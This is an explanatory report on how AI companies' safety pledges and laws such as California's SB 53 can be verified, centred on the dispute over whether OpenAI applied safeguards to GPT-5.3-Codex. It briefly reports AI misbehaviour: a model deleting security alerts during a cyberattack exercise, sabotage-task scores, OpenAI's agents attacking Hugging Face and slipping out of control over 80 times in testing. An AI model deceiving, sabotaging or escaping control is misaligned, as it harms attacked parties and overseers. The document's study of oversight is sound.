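| Bounties at Google, Meta and Microsoft that exclude jailbreaks | Full marks for Microsoft, half for Google and Meta | Stein-Perlman: such programmes arguably comply | The rubric has a point for each of two options, while he considered the least that the wording allows |
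| Red-teaming by the first signatories | 67% for the six that answered the magazine | MIT Technology Review: companies had taken steps | Coverage of every listed risk, against any evidence of progress |
| Model cards in 2024 | 64% average for public reporting | Ben Buchanan, White House adviser: companies had "lived up to" the promise | Seven required contents, against the existence of a card |
| Google's public reporting | Six of seven points | Transformer: Google broke its promise on Gemini 2.5 Pro | A different model, released after the cut-off date |
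| OpenAI's red-teaming | Full marks | People familiar with GPT-4o's testing: the company rushed it | The researchers excluded leaks and scored a different model |
| Meta's testing for self-replication | No credit for covering all the listed risks | Meta told Transformer that it did not specifically test for this | No conflict: the journalist's question confirmed what the researchers could only infer from silence |

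## Have later pledges and laws made compliance easier to check?

Later pledges and laws settle several questions the 2023 commitments left open, especially which models are covered and when a company must report on them. They do less to give outsiders access to confidential records, and California's law largely requires companies to follow safety rules they write themselves.

### What Wang and colleagues proposed

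Wang and colleagues ended their review with three proposals for future commitments.

The first is precise wording that states the goal and the proof required, such as how much red-teaming is enough. Governments like short pledges that the public can read. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping those and moving the detail into an appendix. The White House could have done this in 2023 without changing any of the eight headline promises.

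Their second proposal is to tailor duties to each company, or to its role in the supply chain from training data through models to finished products. A seller of labelled data would have no duty to protect model weights it doesn't own. Companies with several roles, such as Microsoft, would need several sets of duties. Role-based duties seem better than company-specific ones, because companies change their business and sixteen separately negotiated texts would be very hard to compare.

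The third is public verification, under which companies would report regularly, preferably in a standard format, on what they had done under each commitment. Wang and colleagues particularly want these reports to show whether a company changed its behaviour because it signed or would have done the same things anyway. That would have helped readers assess the commitments that critics dismissed as existing practice. But companies would still be reporting on themselves, and a company could fill in every box on weight security without giving outsiders anything they could test. The researchers want disclosures to be verifiable, but they don't explain who would verify the confidential ones.

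Their example of a better design is a set of pledges on image-based sexual abuse that the White House announced in September 2024. They praise the pledges for giving Meta and Microsoft different duties, because the two companies run different platforms on which such images can spread. *White House Announces New Private Sector Voluntary Commitments to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) names the companies that accepted each pledge. Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages, pledged to source its data responsibly but made no pledge about testing models, which it doesn't build.

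The wording improved less. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". That qualifier would make it hard for a reviewer to show that any of the five companies had broken the promise, even though it is clear which companies made it.

### Models, releases and reports

Three later texts are more detailed. In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments, and the other seven included xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do to avoid them.

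The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models.

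| Text | Which models | What triggers the duty | Required evidence | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Those above an undefined frontier or the company's own best model | A "major" or "significant" public release | Public reports | Nobody assigned |
| Seoul, 2024 | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Development and deployment, with risk thresholds set by the company | A published safety framework and public information on how the company applies it | Governments and other trusted bodies, as far as the company thinks appropriate |
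| EU code, 2025 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Placing the model on the EU market | A report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| SB 53, 2026 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | A public report, plus a published framework from large developers | California's attorney general, by investigating or suing |

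The Seoul definition still compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, but the model only has to match them to be covered, not exceed them. California and the EU instead use the amount of computation used in training. Under that test, a competitor's launch can't take a model out of scope, so the meaning of "current" is no longer in dispute. The developer can also determine before release whether a model is covered.

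Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered by a definition based on computation, because developers seldom publish how much they used. A critic may have only an estimate. A precise definition therefore helps the company and a regulator with access to that figure more than it helps the public. Computation is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a fairly small model could be good at one harmful task.

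SB 53 is clearer about releases than the White House commitments are. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to someone else to use, change, copy or combine with other software, and it must publish its report before or at the same time, so a model card published three weeks after launch is late. The one exception is for giving a model to others mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A company might claim this exception for an "experimental" version, but the argument would be weak if anyone could use the model in an app for ordinary work.

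The law lets a developer remove trade secrets or security details from a published document. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers of the document should therefore at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator could later ask for the full version.

These gains cover fewer risks than the White House's sixth commitment. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, which the law measures by harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from one incident. A company could comply without publishing anything about bias or discrimination, which the 2023 text mentions.

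Under the EU code, companies send their fullest report to the AI Office, which can read material too sensitive to publish. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. A European regulator may therefore know much more about a model's tests than a Californian one, even though the public may learn less under the EU's rules than under California's.

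Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, so an auditor can examine a company from the inside without waiting for a leak or an accident. The audits' usefulness will depend on the standards the auditor applies.

The White House accord of September 2026 is closer in style to the 2023 commitments. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, together with Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary "statement of principles" that holds their companies to "robust internal controls". "Robust" was one of the undefined words in the 2023 text. But the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The 2023 commitments had neither.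 An auditor could quickly confirm that a committee exists, but whether a company's controls are robust is a matter of opinion until someone sets a standard for them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A binding law can still leave the meaning of a promise in doubt, as a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released the model, which writes software, in early February 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying dangerous abilities.

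SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, under the framework, OpenAI should apply special safeguards once a model reaches the high level in cybersecurity. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

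OpenAI replied that it did not need these safeguards. It read the framework as requiring them only for a model that combines high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report released with the model. The company had also argued the year before, in the case of GPT-4.1, that the duty in question did not apply.

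OpenAI's reading has some merit. The safeguards are meant to protect against a model that acts against its developer, and a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do that. The company also presumably knows what it intended when it wrote the rule.

But the public had only the written text to go on. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the documents were unambiguous, and accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it in time. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This is the critics' best point. In contract law, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have written it better. A court might not apply this principle to a safety framework, but the same reason applies.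 A company that can choose between two readings on launch day will usually be tempted to choose the less demanding one.

OpenAI's reading also makes the argument depend on long-range autonomy, which is very hard to measure. When it revised the framework, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a "research category", meaning that it might pose severe risks but did not yet meet the criteria for full tracking. OpenAI was still working on threat models and tests for these categories. It told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It has also said it has no definitive way to assess this ability.

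The model's system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks (80%), compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. These are long exercises in which a model has to plan an attack and carry it out across a network. In one, it triggered the security alarms, found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts and then finished the task. This shows some persistence, but it isn't a sign of rebellion, because evading the defences was the aim of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the model failed the hardest exercises on evading defences, and it solved none of the challenges in another set of multi-stage scenarios, run by the security company Irregular. Improved autonomy also doesn't prove that the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards.

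Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on its sabotage tasks, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, although the newer model rarely acted deceptively. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI used this type of argument to justify leaving out the safeguards. However, Apollo's tasks were short and Apollo told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the scores don't measure how long the model could operate by itself.

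Outsiders could not check much further than this. OpenAI described the card's section on cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report, which had informed the Safety Advisory Group's decision that the safeguards were good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a high-level model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and the advisory group is made up of OpenAI's own leaders.

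### What the law changed

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change the plan if necessary instead of violating it. In the terms Abbott and colleagues use for international agreements, the law increased obligation and gave the attorney general and the courts authority over disputes, but left companies to decide much of how precisely their duties are defined.

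Before SB 53, OpenAI could have ignored a complaint about its framework and faced little more than bad publicity. Under the California law, a violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and misleading statements about compliance are also illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The state could therefore examine OpenAI's statement to Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". A large developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI's duty to publish may depend on whether it clarified its rule or rewrote it.

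The law may also discourage precise promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to word it loosely. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a numerical threshold for severe harm that closely resembles California's. In the same passage, the company says that it uses feedback from outside researchers, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate". SB 53 supplied a number for the harm but no comparable standard for consultation. This doesn't show that the law caused the hedge, since companies used such wording long before it.

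No regulator or court appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale internal use. That attack involved other models, so it can't show what the framework required in February.

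California's lawsuit of November 2026 doesn't settle the question either. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles the Midas Project's complaint, but the suit centres on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

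The case also shows that a state with the legal power to demand evidence may still not get it. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) dates that subpoena to 29 September. Seven weeks later, the state complained in its lawsuit that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because the company hasn't answered its "detailed questions".

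An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information. By the state's account, OpenAI told it during the inquiry that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. International Business Times UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The public might not have heard the number without the state's questions, but it still comes from OpenAI, and the state says the company has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

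### How a compliance review would work

Investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and a company has good reasons to give a potential opponent in court as little information as possible. A planned review avoids some of these problems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its own framework. The paper discusses who might conduct the review, what information they could use, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when to hold the review. It gives options for each, from minimal to comprehensive.

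The reviewer first lists each duty in the framework or pledge separately and writes down what would count as meeting it. The company can object at this stage, but the list has to be final before anyone looks at the evidence. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would have asked whether high cybersecurity ability alone required the extra safeguards, or whether they applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have had to answer before it knew how the model had scored. If it said autonomy was also necessary, the reviewer would then have asked which test results would count as long-range autonomy.

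The reviewer also needs access to the documents behind the decision, which here would include the full safeguards report and the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Interviews matter too, because staff may have understood a rule differently from the managers who approved the release. Earlier drafts of the framework could show whether OpenAI had always meant to include autonomy or thought of it later. Those drafts would be useful evidence of good faith, but a private intention shouldn't count for much if it contradicts what the company published.

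The reviewer then makes one of four findings on each duty: the company complied, the company did not comply, the wording is too unclear to apply, or the company withheld the evidence. A single overall grade or a yes-or-no choice would hide too much. With separate findings, a reader could tell whether the remedy was better drafting, more openness or better conduct, which the zeros in Wang and colleagues' scoring do not show.

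Finally, the reviewer publishes a summary. It should list the duties and the finding on each, describe what the reviewer saw, and mention anything the company removed. It can leave out test details and staff names. If the company disagrees with a finding, its reply can appear beside that finding.

A review before release could have settled what OpenAI's rule meant while there was still time to add the safeguards. An annual audit is easier to organise, but its findings on a model released in February might not arrive until the company had replaced the model. A sensible compromise would be to review the company's general practices every year and briefly check the relevant duties whenever a model reaches a new risk level.

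Reviews also differ in depth. Under the 2026 White House accord, for example, two companies could both have an external auditor and get very different degrees of scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited period, while at the highest they verify continuously and allow for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive them. Stating the level would stop a company from presenting a week of interviews as a full inspection.

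### The limits of a review

Reviews take money and staff time, which Homewood and colleagues count among their main drawbacks, along with risks to information security and the company's reputation. OpenAI and Google can easily pay, but a fixed cost weighs more on a small developer. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a law on audits could do the same. But a small company with a dangerous model would then escape review.

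Confidentiality limits what the public learns more than what the reviewer learns, so readers of the summary have to trust the reviewer's judgment. That is harder when the company pays the reviewer, as with Accenture's work at Anthropic. Financial auditing has the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect the auditors' work. AI auditors in the United States do not yet seem to have a comparable inspector.

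Better access doesn't make a vague criterion clearer, whether it is "advancing privacy" in the 2023 text or "robust internal controls" in the 2026 accord. The reviewer can then invent a criterion, as Wang and colleagues did, or report that the promise has no definite meaning. Inventing a criterion gives the public an answer, but the company can fairly reply that it never agreed to be judged by it.

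Long-range autonomy is a harder case because the phrase is reasonably clear but autonomy is difficult to measure. A reviewer inside OpenAI in February 2026 would have seen the proxy tests and heard the experts' reasons, and could have judged whether the company had been careful in reaching its conclusion. The reviewer could not have run a definitive test of the model's autonomy, because OpenAI didn't have one. The framework could have dealt with this by stating what to assume when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity, where it treated the model as high-risk because it could not rule the risk out. If it had applied the same rule to autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex might well have needed the safeguards on either reading.
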